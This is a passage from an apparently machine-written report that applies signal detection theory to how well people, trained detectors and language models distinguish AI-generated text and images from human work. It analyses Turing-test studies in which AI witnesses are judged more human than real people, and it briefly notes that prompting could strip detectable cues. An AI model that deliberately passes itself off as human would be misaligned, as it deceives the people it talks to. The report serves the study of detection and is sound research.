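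Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that ordinary training can in principle produce a model whose text no small program can tell from the text it was trained on. If such a program existed, a developer could build it into the model and make the model less likely to write whatever the program flags, which would improve the model's predictions. So if a slightly larger model predicts hardly any better, no such program exists. The result covers every judge below a chosen size that examines a limited number of tokens at a time, and the required model size grows only moderately with the size of the judge.

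The theorem is less informative about actual chatbots. It concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's leading models, and assumes that training finds the best model of a given size. It also compares the model with its training text, but a chatbot's later training may make it less like that text.

A judge does not necessarily have to be powerful to expose a powerful model. Cao and Vempala describe a text that states a large number and then its prime factors. A person can write one easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that has to continue from the large number must factor it, which is probably infeasible if the primes are big enough, but the judge only has to multiply. This example does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem allows the model's running time to grow extremely fast with the length of text that the judge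 examines.

Mitropolsky and colleagues regard indistinguishability to every possible judge as a "very strong requirement" that has no good test, because there are infinitely many conversations to try. Their version of the Turing test names a particular judge instead, and some variants also limit the amount of interaction. This makes the test practical, but it gives up the main attraction of the ideal observer, which is a verdict that holds for everyone.

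### A ceiling that nobody can measure

Nobody can build the ideal observer for natural language. The AI half of the likelihood ratio is sometimes available, but the human half is the probability that a person would write exactly this text, and almost every text of any real length is new. Even in vision research, where experimenters can control every pixel, *Image-Computable Ideal Observers for Tasks with Natural Stimuli* notes that most findings come from relatively simple tasks and images. Kersten and Mamassian say that researchers often simplify the problem because the true ideal observer is too hard to calculate.

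Testers can find a minimum for the ideal observer's performance. As Garland points out, if a detector reaches a balanced accuracy of a, then TV is at least 2a − 1. GPTZero correctly classified 77.4% of the single conversations in the *Inverse Turing Bench*, so the TV between the human and AI conversations is at least 0.55, subject to sampling error. Its 89.4% accuracy on pairs implies almost the same minimum, 0.54, through the limit on the AUC, whereas the interrogators' own 54.6% would have implied a minimum of only 0.05. Better detectors raise the minimum, and some developers try to approximate the ideal rule directly. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), for example, uses a detector that approximates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

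No comparable method gives a maximum for TV. If every known detector fails, TV may be small or the detectors may be bad, and Garland warns against treating their failure as proof that TV is small. A test based on the ideal observer can therefore show that a system fails, but not that it passes.

Almost every system would fail a test that used the ideal observer. To keep that observer's forced-choice accuracy on fifty independent messages at or below 55%, an AI would need a d′ of no more than 0.025 per message, which corresponds to 50.7% accuracy on single messages. Distinguishing that figure from 50% would take about 19,000 comparisons. The ideal observer could use any quirk to identify the AI, including odd spacing that no reader would notice. An invisible watermark would make a system fail completely against an observer with the key, even though the system would still deceive just as many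 people.

Individual people would also fail a test judged by an ideal observer. Anyone with a favourite phrase or a habitual misspelling writes differently from the population as a whole, and the ideal observer would detect the difference given enough messages. A standard that no individual human could meet is a strange definition of passing as human. A tester could relax the standard by asking whether the AI is further from the human average than a typical person is, but that would still require distances that nobody can measure.

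These objections seem decisive against using the ideal observer as a pass mark. But most of its defenders in perception research have only ever treated it as a ceiling with which to compare real judges, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that every system would fail. A ceiling can also show that a university is asking its detector for something impossible, as Garland's calculations do. For judgements about claims, the counterpart of the ideal observer is someone who believes exactly as much as the evidence warrants.

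The ideal observer's performance is still hard to measure, because the best available detector gives only a lower bound on it. If a judge has a d′ of 1 and the best detector has a d′ of 2 on the same texts, the judge's efficiency is at most 25%. If someone builds a detector with a d′ of 4 a year later, that limit falls to about 6%, although neither the judge nor the texts have changed.

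## Does a failure to detect lie in the output or in the observer?

When people can't tell AI text from human text, either the two are so similar that the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart, or people overlook information that is there. Both produce the same low score. Another observer could do better only in the second case, where the score mostly describes the people who took the test.

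If any judge can tell the two kinds of text apart after seeing exactly what the others saw, the information needed to do so was present, and the others failed to use it.

### The same answers, different judges

Zhao and colleagues built their experiments around this distinction. They used eight short stories from a psychological test in which characters lie, joke or misunderstand each other, and test takers have to explain what a character was thinking or doing. They kept only correct answers, so that mistakes couldn't reveal whether a person or an AI had written them, and paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same story. More than 3,800 people then judged one pair each. About half saw answers by GPT-4 and the rest by GPT-5. Some had to pick out the AI answer and others the human one.

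The two GPT models also acted as judges, each on the pairs that contained its own generation's answers. The table shows the d′ values.

| Judge | GPT-4's answers, find the AI | GPT-4's answers, find the human | GPT-5's answers, find the AI | GPT-5's answers, find the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| The model that wrote the answers | 0.79 | −1.11 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

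(Zhao and colleagues leave out the usual adjustment for forced choice, so these values need dividing by √2 before anyone compares them with the other forced-choice values in this report. People's 0.77 becomes 0.54.)

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical classifier that used only 12 features of the answers, such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition. It identified the source correctly in 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of those with GPT-5. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the classifier used 12 features and there were only 120 pairs. But GPT-5 was about as accurate when it judged the pairs without having been trained on them. The answers clearly contained information that could identify their source, and people didn't use most of it.

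People's scores support the same conclusion. The answers were identical in both versions, but people did much better when they looked for the AI than when they looked for the human, so the difference must come from the judges.

Efficiency, the squared ratio of a judge's d′ to the ideal observer's, gives a rough idea of how much people missed. With GPT-5 standing in for the ideal observer, their efficiency at finding the AI answer is

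(0.77/2.09)² ≈ 14%

GPT-5 could have matched them with about a seventh of the evidence, and with about 2% of it when the task was to find the human answer.

Even 14% is probably too high an estimate of people's efficiency. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair, from eight judgements per task, and then averaged the results. After the correction for extreme rates, the highest possible d′ was 2.56, for eight correct judgements out of eight, so GPT-5's 2.09 was close to the maximum. Based on a back-calculation from the averages, GPT-5 seems to have been right about 91% of the time and people about 65%, which would put people's efficiency nearer 8%.

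GPT-5 is only a stand-in for the ideal observer, and the GPT-4 results show that a stand-in can give misleading figures. If a tester had used GPT-4 as the benchmark for detecting its own answers, people's efficiency at finding the AI would have been (1.36/0.79)², or about 300%. No one can outperform an ideal observer, so a figure above 100% shows that GPT-4 was a poor benchmark. If a stand-in outperformed people but still fell short of the ideal, the figure would be below 100%, and the tester could easily mistake it for people's true efficiency.

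To see where people went wrong, Zhao and colleagues fitted more classifiers that predicted each group's choices from the same 12 features. They then compared the weight each group gave a feature with the weight that feature deserved, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (a perfect match). GPT-5 scored 0.92 in both tasks. People scored 0.62 when they looked for the AI and 0.35 when they looked for the human.

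GPT-5's answers had fewer typos and denser punctuation than the human ones, but people made little use of either clue. They still relied on length, which had distinguished GPT-4 from human writers but did not distinguish GPT-5. Frequent chatbot users didn't rely on length when looking for the AI, and they interpreted the punctuation and typos correctly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the others were following rules that had worked on older models. That seems likely, although frequent users may differ from other people in ways besides experience.

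People's scores therefore fell from one model generation to the next because of both the output and the observer. The classifier's accuracy also dropped, which suggests that GPT-5's answers contained less information about their source, and people's way of reading the answers was out of date.

Finding clues that identified GPT-5 in one set of outputs doesn't show that those clues would remain under a different prompt. GPT-5 was answering questions about stories, with no instruction to pass as a person. A prompt that asked for a few typos and less punctuation might remove much of what the classifier relied on.

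### Worse than guessing

Some judges do worse than chance, which can't happen if they are only guessing. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, for example, interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona were right in only 27% of games, a d′ of about −0.87. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right in 73%.

A tester could have justified the reversal without hindsight. Suppose the tester had seen only the games with students, in which GPT-4.5 won 69%, and concluded that interrogators usually mistook the model for the human. If the tester had then reversed the verdicts of the Prolific workers, a separate group, 76% would have been correct. By the formula that links the AUC to total variation distance (TV), an accuracy of 73% on pairs requires a TV of at least 0.27. An accuracy of exactly 50% would have given no evidence of any distance.

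So the conversations were distinguishable, but the interrogators had a mistaken idea of what humans are like, and GPT-4.5 matched it better than the real people did. Deception is still a concern, because a user with the same mistaken idea would be more likely to trust the machine than a person.

Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a win rate of 73% passes more comfortably than one of 50%. That is reasonable in a test of whether a machine can deceive people. In a test of whether it is indistinguishable from a person, the best possible win rate is 50%, and a large departure in either direction counts against the machine. By that standard, LLaMa's 56% is much closer to passing than GPT-4.5's 73%.

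A lean towards "human" can produce a negative d′ when the d′ is calculated from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. *Represented but misread* gives the standard argument that bias can't do this, because it changes the cut-off for all texts alike and can't make human texts look more AI-like than AI texts. That argument is correct for forced choice and for the AUC, but not always for a d′ calculated from a single pair of rates. Suppose the AI and human humps have the same average, but the AI hump is half as wide, and a cautious judge sets the cut-off one human standard deviation above the average. The judge calls 16% of human texts and 2% of AI texts "AI", which gives a d′ of −1, although the AUC is exactly 0.5.

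Assume only that the two distributions are symmetrical. If a judge calls fewer than half of the AI texts "AI" and more than half of the human texts "AI", the average AI text lies below the cut-off and the average human text above it. The judge therefore has the order reversed, however wide each distribution is. If both rates are below half, the result is ambiguous and the tester needs confidence ratings or a forced choice.

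Gray and colleagues' untrained participants of typical ability had a negative d′ when they judged AI-made faces, both in pairs and singly. Unequal widths of the two distributions are therefore an unlikely explanation, and the AI-made faces probably also looked more real to these people than the real ones did.

A judge can also score below chance because of a habit unrelated to its beliefs about people. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 had a d′ of −1.11 when it looked for the human answer, but 0.79 when it looked for the AI one. A judge with a consistently false belief about people should have failed at both tasks. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whichever one it was asked to find. Its own answers were usually longer than people's, so the habit helped it find the AI answer and hurt it when it looked for the human one. Asking the question both ways is an easy method of separating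 a false belief about people from such a habit.

### Can a language model be the observer?

Language models would be convenient judges because they are cheap, they can read thousands of texts, and a tester can give the same version of a model the same task many times. GPT-5 succeeded in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but other models have had mixed results.

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 109 psychology students judge 500 transcripts from an earlier online Turing test. Half of the witnesses were people, and the rest were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or ELIZA. The original interrogators had been right in 64.8% of these conversations. The students were right 48.6% of the time, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%.

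GPT-4 identified ELIZA every time, so it wasn't answering at random. It did worst on the most successful GPT-4 witness, which it called AI in only 29.1% of conversations, while it called the human witnesses AI in 65.2%. These rates give a c of only 0.08, which means GPT-4 had almost no bias toward either answer, and a d′ of about −0.94, which means it tended to judge this AI witness more human than the human witnesses. Unequal variances in its judgments of the two kinds of witness can't explain this reversal, because the rates lie on opposite sides of 50%.

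The students called the same witness AI in 22% of conversations and the human witnesses AI in 41.8%, which gives a d′ of about −0.57. Because both rates are below 50%, a difference in the widths of the two distributions could in principle explain the negative value, but the AI distribution would have to be only about a quarter as wide as the human one. It seems more likely that the students found the AI witness more humanlike, on average, than the human witnesses.

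The students did worse than the interrogators even though, apart from timing, the transcripts showed them everything the interrogators saw. Most of the information was therefore in the transcripts, and the students failed to use it. It isn't clear why. The interrogators may have done better because they chose questions to settle their own doubts and knew what kind of answer would settle them, whereas the students read answers to someone else's questions. But Rathi and colleagues point out that the interrogators, unlike the students, had come through social media, so the two groups may simply have differed.

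In a further test, GPT-4 read 50 of the transcripts in sequence and could look back at its earlier verdicts. Nobody told it which verdicts were correct, but it was right 58% of the time. If that result holds for other transcripts, part of GPT-4's earlier failure came from seeing each conversation in isolation.

A more common problem with language models as judges is that they hardly ever answer "AI". Lancaster University's *Turing text editions*, a pilot study presented in July 2026, used a made-up dating app on which people and AI systems exchanged three questions each and then guessed whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI systems answered "human" all 36 times, so they were right about all 18 human partners and wrong about all 18 AI partners. After the log-linear correction, their d′ is 0 and their c is about 1.94, the highest of any judge so far in this report.

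A d′ of 0 at such an extreme cut-off is very weak evidence of the judge's ability, because if every text falls below the cut-off, the tester can't see how the judge orders them. The 36 guesses also came from just two models, each with three prompts. The same caution applies to a study in which seven chatbots identified just three AI participants in 98 tests. The headline of Agarwal's (2026) October report on the study, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, attributes the result to the chatbots' skill at imitation, but judges who almost always answer "human" would produce the same result even if the imitation were poor.

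The people in the Lancaster pilot correctly identified 17 of their 18 AI partners, but this alone doesn't show how well they can tell AI from humans. The conversations between two people were still incomplete, so there was no false-alarm rate. Their d′ will be about 1.4 if they turn out to suspect half of their human partners as well, and 0 if they suspect 17 of 18. Lancaster University makes the same point and warns against treating the pilot as an estimate of how people or AI systems in general would perform.

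Confidence ratings can show whether a judge who always answers "human" can tell AI messages from human ones at all. In pilot work for *Represented but misread*, four commercial models judged short German chat messages written by students and by two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of the four labelled more than 16% of the AI messages "AI", and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own. All four failed about equally by fooling rate, but their confidence ratings were very different. Opus 4.6 had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it ordered the messages fairly well but had its cut-off in the wrong place. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, so moving its cut-off would not have helped.

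### Information that never reaches the answer

Researchers can only infer what people noticed from the choices they made, but they can look inside a language model whose weights are public. The main experiments in *Represented but misread* used six open-weight models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers, in this case to predict whether a person or an AI wrote the text. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about who or what wrote them, whatever answer the model gives.

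The study used three sets of German texts: the chat messages (cut to 25 words each), segments of local newspaper articles, and summaries of textbook chapters. The table shows how often each judge would rank a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text. For the models' own answers, the ranking depends on how strongly the model favoured "AI" over "human", so a reluctance to say "AI" doesn't affect the result.

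| Judge | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using word frequencies | 89% | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Probes inside the models (median) | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| The models' own answers, after post-training (range) | 28–58% | 24–52% | 36–68% |
| EditLens, a trained detector | 57% | 73% | 99% |

The models contained the information internally, but it hardly affected their answers, and several models ranked the texts in reverse order. A tester who relied on those answers would have concluded that the texts were nearly indistinguishable, even though a program that counted words could separate most of them.

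Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made this worse. The models' answers became less sensitive in 14 of 18 comparisons, with an average fall in d′ of 0.34. The effect varied considerably, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three versions of the prompt that the study tried. Still, a post-trained model can't be assumed to be the better judge.

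When judging the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI. However, the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. The models' cues may have suited essays, but they were wrong for an AI imitating a group chat.

Two further results suggest that the kind of text matters a great deal. Most probes trained on newspaper segments got the order backwards when applied to the chat messages, with a median d′ of around −0.5. In a separate experiment, adding about 2,000 correctly labelled human and AI news articles to one model's training improved its answers on the newspaper and textbook texts but reversed them on the chats. A feature that indicates AI writing in a newspaper can indicate human writing in a chat, so a judge that learns a correct rule from one kind of text can do worse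 than chance on another.

People may have had less trouble with these messages. In a separate experiment, human readers had an AUC of 0.82, close to the probes' 83%. If that AUC pools ratings from many readers, a typical reader may do better or worse. Still, it suggests that the 14% efficiency in Zhao and colleagues' experiment may not apply to people in general, because how much they miss seems to depend heavily on the material.

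A tester can therefore use a language model as an observer, but only after checking it on texts of the same kind and of known origin, using confidence ratings or forced choice. The model's explanations need separate checking. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 usually named features that had influenced its choices, but it often got their direction wrong. It gave greater detail, easier sentences and a more analytical tone as signs of AI, yet it tended to judge texts with these features to be human, so someone who learned detection from its explanations could learn rules that GPT-5 didn't follow. On the same scale from −1 to 1, agreement between its explanations and its choices was only about 0.30, well below the figure for people.

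### Detectors trained for the job

A trained detector avoids some of these problems because its developers fit its answers directly to examples of human and AI output. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October, is the largest comparison with human judges. It covers 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The details below come from the 2025 manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*

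The researchers collected human and AI responses in six tasks, including captions for photographs, word associations and conversations of up to 24 messages. Most of the AI systems are now old; GPT-3.5 was among the newest in the conversation task. Human judges saw one response or conversation at a time. For comparison, the researchers trained a support vector machine, a simple, long-established classifier, on numerical summaries of the text.

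On captions, people labeled 46% of the AI responses and 33% of the human ones "AI", which gives a d′ of about 0.34. The classifier labeled 83% and 28% "AI", a d′ of about 1.54, even though it never saw the photographs. Taken at face value, these figures put people's efficiency at 5% at most. But pooling the answers of many judges lowers their d′ somewhat, so a typical individual's efficiency may have been higher.

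For conversations, people again had a d′ of about 0.34, even though they read the whole exchange, while the classifier reached about 0.83 judging single sentences. People did especially badly on Blenderbot, an older chatbot. When two AI systems talked to each other, judges took Blenderbot for a person 67% of the time, slightly more often than they recognised conversations between two people as human (64%). Yet Blenderbot was the easiest system for the classifier to detect. How human a machine seems to people can be a poor guide to how closely its output resembles human output.

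The comparison may have been unfair to people, because the classifier had learned from a large set of labelled responses and most of the people had seen none. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a version in which people got feedback on a small number of practice trials, and they retrained the classifier on the same small number. People then did better than the classifier on captions, still did worse on word associations, and did about equally well on conversations. On captions, at least, the classifier's earlier lead seems to have come from its extra examples rather than greater skill at reading.

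The classifier also did worse on AI systems it hadn't seen in training. It still outperformed people on captions and word associations, but did slightly worse than they did on conversations, where it had only single sentences to go on.

These results make it harder to say whether the information was absent or merely unused. The fully trained classifier shows that the responses contained it, but using it may require knowing how a particular AI system tends to write, which a person meeting that system for the first time can't know. That person is like an ideal observer who doesn't know which model wrote the text, and who makes more mistakes than one who does, despite reasoning perfectly. It would therefore be harsh to call the person's mistakes a failure of reading.

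Letting judges ask their own questions can reduce this disadvantage. When Zhang and colleagues let people question a person and GPT-3.5 through a phone app, the judges identified the AI every time. But the two tests differed in several ways. In the app, GPT-3.5 sometimes told judges it was an AI, and the length and timing of its replies also gave it away. With a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had its safeguards disabled, judges made some mistakes but became more accurate as conversations got longer. People reading the finished conversations had gained little from extra length.

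Current detectors are often better than people, but their error rates vary widely with the material. GPTZero misjudged about one in ten conversation pairs in the *Inverse Turing Bench*, while Pangram missed nearly all the passages by Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned ChatGPT. In *Represented but misread*, EditLens would rate the human text as more AI-like than the AI text in about 1% of random human–AI pairs for textbook summaries, 27% for newspaper segments and 43% for chat messages. The chat messages were a severe test because they were 25 words long and in German, and EditLens's developers had trained it on English.

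A detector's failure is therefore as ambiguous as a person's. The word-frequency classifier, trained on other messages from the same collection, ordered 89% of the pairs of chat messages correctly, whereas EditLens's 57% alone would have suggested that the messages were almost indistinguishable from the students' own. Pangram's failure on the fine-tuned passages has no such second result for comparison, so it is unclear whether the differences had disappeared or Pangram had not been trained to detect them. Training a simple classifier on some of those passages and testing it on the rest would be an easy first check, but if that classifier also failed, the question would remain open.

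## Do training and warnings improve discrimination or only raise suspicion?

If people overlook real clues, training should help them, and the case for the expert examiner depends on this. But a course can also raise the number of AI texts people catch without teaching them anything about AI text. Suppose an ordinary user has a d′ of 0.5 and leans towards "human", with a c of 0.5. This user calls 40% of AI texts and 23% of human texts "AI". A course that only raises suspicion moves c to −0.5 without changing d′. The user now catches 77% of AI texts but also calls 60% of human texts "AI". On a test with equal numbers of each, the user gets 59% right both before and after the course.

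If training only makes people more suspicious, "experts" will be fooled less often than ordinary users without being any better at discrimination. A tester who reports only the fooling rate will then wrongly conclude that they are more skilled.

Changing how readily someone answers "AI" can still help if they have some skill. Judge B, who had a d′ of 1.45 but hardly ever answered "AI", would go from 67% to about 77% correct by moving the cut-off to the midpoint. Judge A, who couldn't tell the texts apart at all, would gain nothing. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng similarly argue in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people fall for false news for different reasons and so need different remedies.

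### Liars and detectives

Researchers who study lying have worked on this problem the longest. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. On average, people were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to judge statements true. The average d′ was 0.24, and the two rates imply a c of about 0.18.

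The studies differed mainly in how readily people believed statements. After allowing for chance, the standard deviation between studies was 8 percentage points for the share of statements people believed and less than 5 for the share they judged correctly. In studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths, so counting only the lies they caught would mostly have measured how suspicious they were.

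Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, found that neither training nor experience, such as police investigators have in detecting lies, affected how well people discriminated between truth and deceit. Both appeared to make people more likely to answer "deceit".

A follow-up study, *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005), suggests that the investigators were biased towards guilt rather than towards "deceit". The researchers recorded prison inmates confessing both to crimes they had committed and to crimes they had not. They then played ten confessions, half of them false, to 61 students and 57 investigators. The students were right 59% of the time and the investigators 48%, though the investigators were more confident. The investigators too often believed the confessions, whereas in the earlier work investigators had too often disbelieved denials.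 Both mistakes come from presuming guilt, so investigators can lean towards "lie" in one task and "true" in another.

The investigators might have done badly only because they expected few false confessions. In a second experiment, the researchers told new participants that exactly half the confessions were true. The table compares these participants with those in the first experiment who watched the same videos. A false confession counts as the signal, and the d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates.

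| Judges of the videos | False confessions called false | True confessions called false | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, not told the share | 50% | 44% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Students, told it was half | 54% | 47% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Investigators, not told the share | 26% | 42% | −0.43 | 0.42 |
| Investigators, told it was half | 47% | 50% | −0.08 | 0.04 |

The instruction almost entirely removed the investigators' bias, but their accuracy rose no higher than chance. Their d′ rose from clearly negative to about zero. This may reflect slightly better discrimination, or it may be luck, since there were 28 investigators in one group, 20 in the other and only ten confessions. The investigators remained much more confident than the students.

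These experiments give little reason to rely on professional lie detectors, but they don't rule out that people can learn to discriminate. Kassin and colleagues suspect that police training is at fault, because it teaches visual signs of lying, such as looking away, that don't distinguish liars from honest people. Judges who only heard the confessions did better than those who also saw them. Training in cues that do distinguish them might have had a different result.

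### Learning to doubt the news

For news, by contrast, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants, found that people distinguish true from false fairly well and err on the side of scepticism. Training that only made them more sceptical would probably do more harm than good.

The online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* try to train people by having them play a producer of fake news. The designers call this method inoculation because they hope that handling the tricks in a weak form will protect players against them later, as a vaccine does. Early studies reported that players trusted fake news less afterwards. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies. The original ratings were on seven-point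 scales, so the reanalysis could use ROC curves to separate discrimination from bias.

They concluded that, when the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination and made players more inclined to call everything false. In one study, players' average AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.75, and a control group's rose from 0.70 to 0.71. In another, the players' average rose from 0.86 to 0.89 and the control group's from 0.84 to 0.86. The players' extra gain was about 0.01 each time. In both studies, though, players shifted towards answering "false" by about 0.13 more than the control group, on a bias scale from −1 to 1.

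The largest of the five studies is harder to interpret. Its 13,564 players rated the same five news items before and after playing *Bad News*, and their average AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham call the effect almost negligible because it is only 0.17 of the standard deviation between players. But each player's AUC came from just two true items and three fake ones, so individual scores are very noisy, which increases the standard deviation and makes any effect look small. Under the equal-width model, this rise corresponds to a gain in d′ of more than 0.2, about as much as people's whole ability to detect lies. But the study had no control group, so the gain may have come from seeing the same items twice.

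Supporters of inoculation have since replied. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without increasing bias. By contrast, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which covers 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more inclined to answer "false" and did not improve discrimination.

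Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the 33 experiments come from the method's proponents, and that a second team collected new data and agreed with Modirrousta-Galian and Higham. These points call for caution but don't refute the result. Both large analyses use signal detection theory, so the choice of experiments or the details of the statistics must account for the disagreement. Running one method on both sets of experiments would show which. For now, it seems safest to assume that any gain in discrimination from these games is small.

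A more encouraging result in the sceptical analysis is that paying people for correct answers improved their discrimination without changing their lean. They evidently had some ability that they weren't using when they weren't paid for accuracy.

### Trained on AI images

Studies of AI images give better reasons to think that training improves discrimination. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute talk and then judged 40 more. The talk used 50 AI images and 7 real ones to illustrate common flaws, such as malformed hands, garbled lettering and shadows that fall the wrong way.

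After a talk full of fakes, the analysts' accuracy rose from 72% to about 81%. Most of the gain came from real images, which they recognised 14 percentage points more often, even though the talk might have been expected to make them suspicious of everything. That leaves a gain of about 4 points on the AI images. A change in how readily they called an image fake can't raise both shares on its own, so they probably got better at telling the images apart.

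The confidence interval for the gain on real images is wide, running from 0.7 to 27.7 points. Every analyst attended the talk, so practice on the first 40 images may explain some of the improvement. Half the analysts saw the two sets of images in the reverse order, which rules out a difference in difficulty between the sets as the explanation, but not practice.

Earlier training courses mostly increased suspicion of real images. Kamali and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on AI faces by nearly 20 points and lowered it on real faces by 5. The drop on real faces is a drawback, but it doesn't mean that the trainees learned nothing. If they started with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, their d′ would have risen from about 0.5 to 0.9. The result would be different if false alarms were very rare at the start, because d′ is sensitive to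 small changes in the false-alarm rate near zero. The super-recognisers whom Gray and colleagues trained also gained sensitivity and became less inclined to answer "real".

It's not clear why the analysts avoided the extra suspicion. The speaker may have helped by warning them not to rely too much on any single clue and by discussing the limits of looking for flaws. Examples may also matter, since Kamali and colleagues cite a study in which a written checklist without examples or feedback made no significant difference.

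For text, Russell and colleagues' panel is still the best evidence that experts can tell AI writing from human writing better than ordinary users, and are not just more suspicious. Ordinary users perform close to chance, and no change in their cut-off for calling a text AI-written could produce results like the panel's. Nobody has shown that a short course can train people to judge text this well.

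### What a warning can do

A general warning, such as "some of these posts are fake", doesn't indicate which ones. An ideal observer would already use all the information in each post, so the warning could change only the observer's cut-off. Real people might also look harder, which would raise their sensitivity. But in a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues, cited by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true and false headlines alike.

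A specific warning, such as "this video is fake", adds information, and people who trust it can discriminate as well as whoever issued it. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* compares people who watched a deepfake with and without a warning. Those who got the warning rated the video as much more likely to be fake and as somewhat less reliable. But everyone watched a deepfake, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. A warning that made people distrust every video would have produced the same ratings.

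Recognising a fake doesn't necessarily stop it from influencing people. In an experiment from *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, participants watched a deepfake that implicated a man in wrongdoing, after the researchers had told them specifically that it was fake. They still leaned towards thinking him guilty, while people who had seen a video with no evidence about him were close to "impossible to say". If the warned viewers had been tested only on whether the video was AI-generated, they would have counted as undeceived.

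Asking people whether something is AI-generated is itself a kind of warning. Yan and colleagues did not mention AI teammates until the task was over, and their participants had a d′ of only 0.12. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, asked people after every post whether a computer had generated it. Their 785 participants judged 30 posts each and had an average d′ of 1.64, ranging from 0.87 for social media posts with only text to 2.83 for those with text and a picture. They too leaned towards answering "human". A judge with a d′ of 1.64 and a neutral cut-off would be right 79% of the time, so Shen and colleagues understate the average when they describe it as slightly better than guessing.

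The repeated question doesn't explain the whole difference between these two studies, because many of the AI posts had pictures that didn't match their text, which gave them away, and a chat partner offers no such clue. Tordjman's study comes closer to a comparison on one kind of material, since its radiologists looked at X-rays before and after learning that some were fake. But the first result is a share of radiologists and the second is a share of images judged correctly, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

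A clean test would show the same real and AI items to people with and without a warning, but it is difficult to measure detection in the unwarned group. One possible method comes from the fifth experiment in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. The researchers did not tell the 200 participants that any of the speeches might be fabricated, and asked only what came to mind after each. A tester could count how often people mention possible fakery after fabricated speeches and after real ones, which would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

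Without a design of this kind, laboratory results probably make people look more suspicious than they are. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, trained participants on labelled examples before testing them on faces and voices. They caution that people who expect fakes may be less inclined to answer "real" than they would be in everyday life.

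### When AI is rare

Leaning towards "human" can be reasonable. If nearly everyone a person talks to is human, a slightly odd message is more likely to come from an odd human than from a machine. The best cut-off for calling an item AI-made therefore depends on the base rate, the share of items that are AI-made.

Call that share p. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ideal observer's cut-off is a likelihood ratio of (1 − p)/p. To turn this into a value of c, measure the evidence x from the midpoint between the two humps, so that the average human item lies at −d′/2 and the average AI item at d′/2. For bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is simply d′ times x. The best cut-off is therefore

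c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

and the hit rate at that cut-off is Φ(d′/2 − c).

For a judge with a d′ of 1, the best c is 0 when half the items are AI-made, and the judge catches 69% of the AI-made ones. When one item in ten is AI-made, the best c is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and over 95% of the AI-made items fool the judge, as in the earlier ideal-observer example. The AI system and the judge's sensitivity are the same in both cases.

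The cautious judge makes fewer mistakes than one who keeps the cut-off at the midpoint, even though such caution looks absurd. Among 1,000 items, of which 100 are AI-made, the cautious judge misses about 96 AI-made items and wrongly accuses 3 people, making about 99 mistakes. The midpoint judge would miss only 31 but wrongly accuse 278 people, and four out of five accusations would be false. The cautious judge barely improves on always answering "human", which produces 100 mistakes, because the evidence is so weak and AI so rare.

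Better judges also miss a larger share of AI output when it is rare, though the increase is smaller than for weaker judges. The table shows the fooling rate for a judge who knows the base rate and uses the best cut-off.

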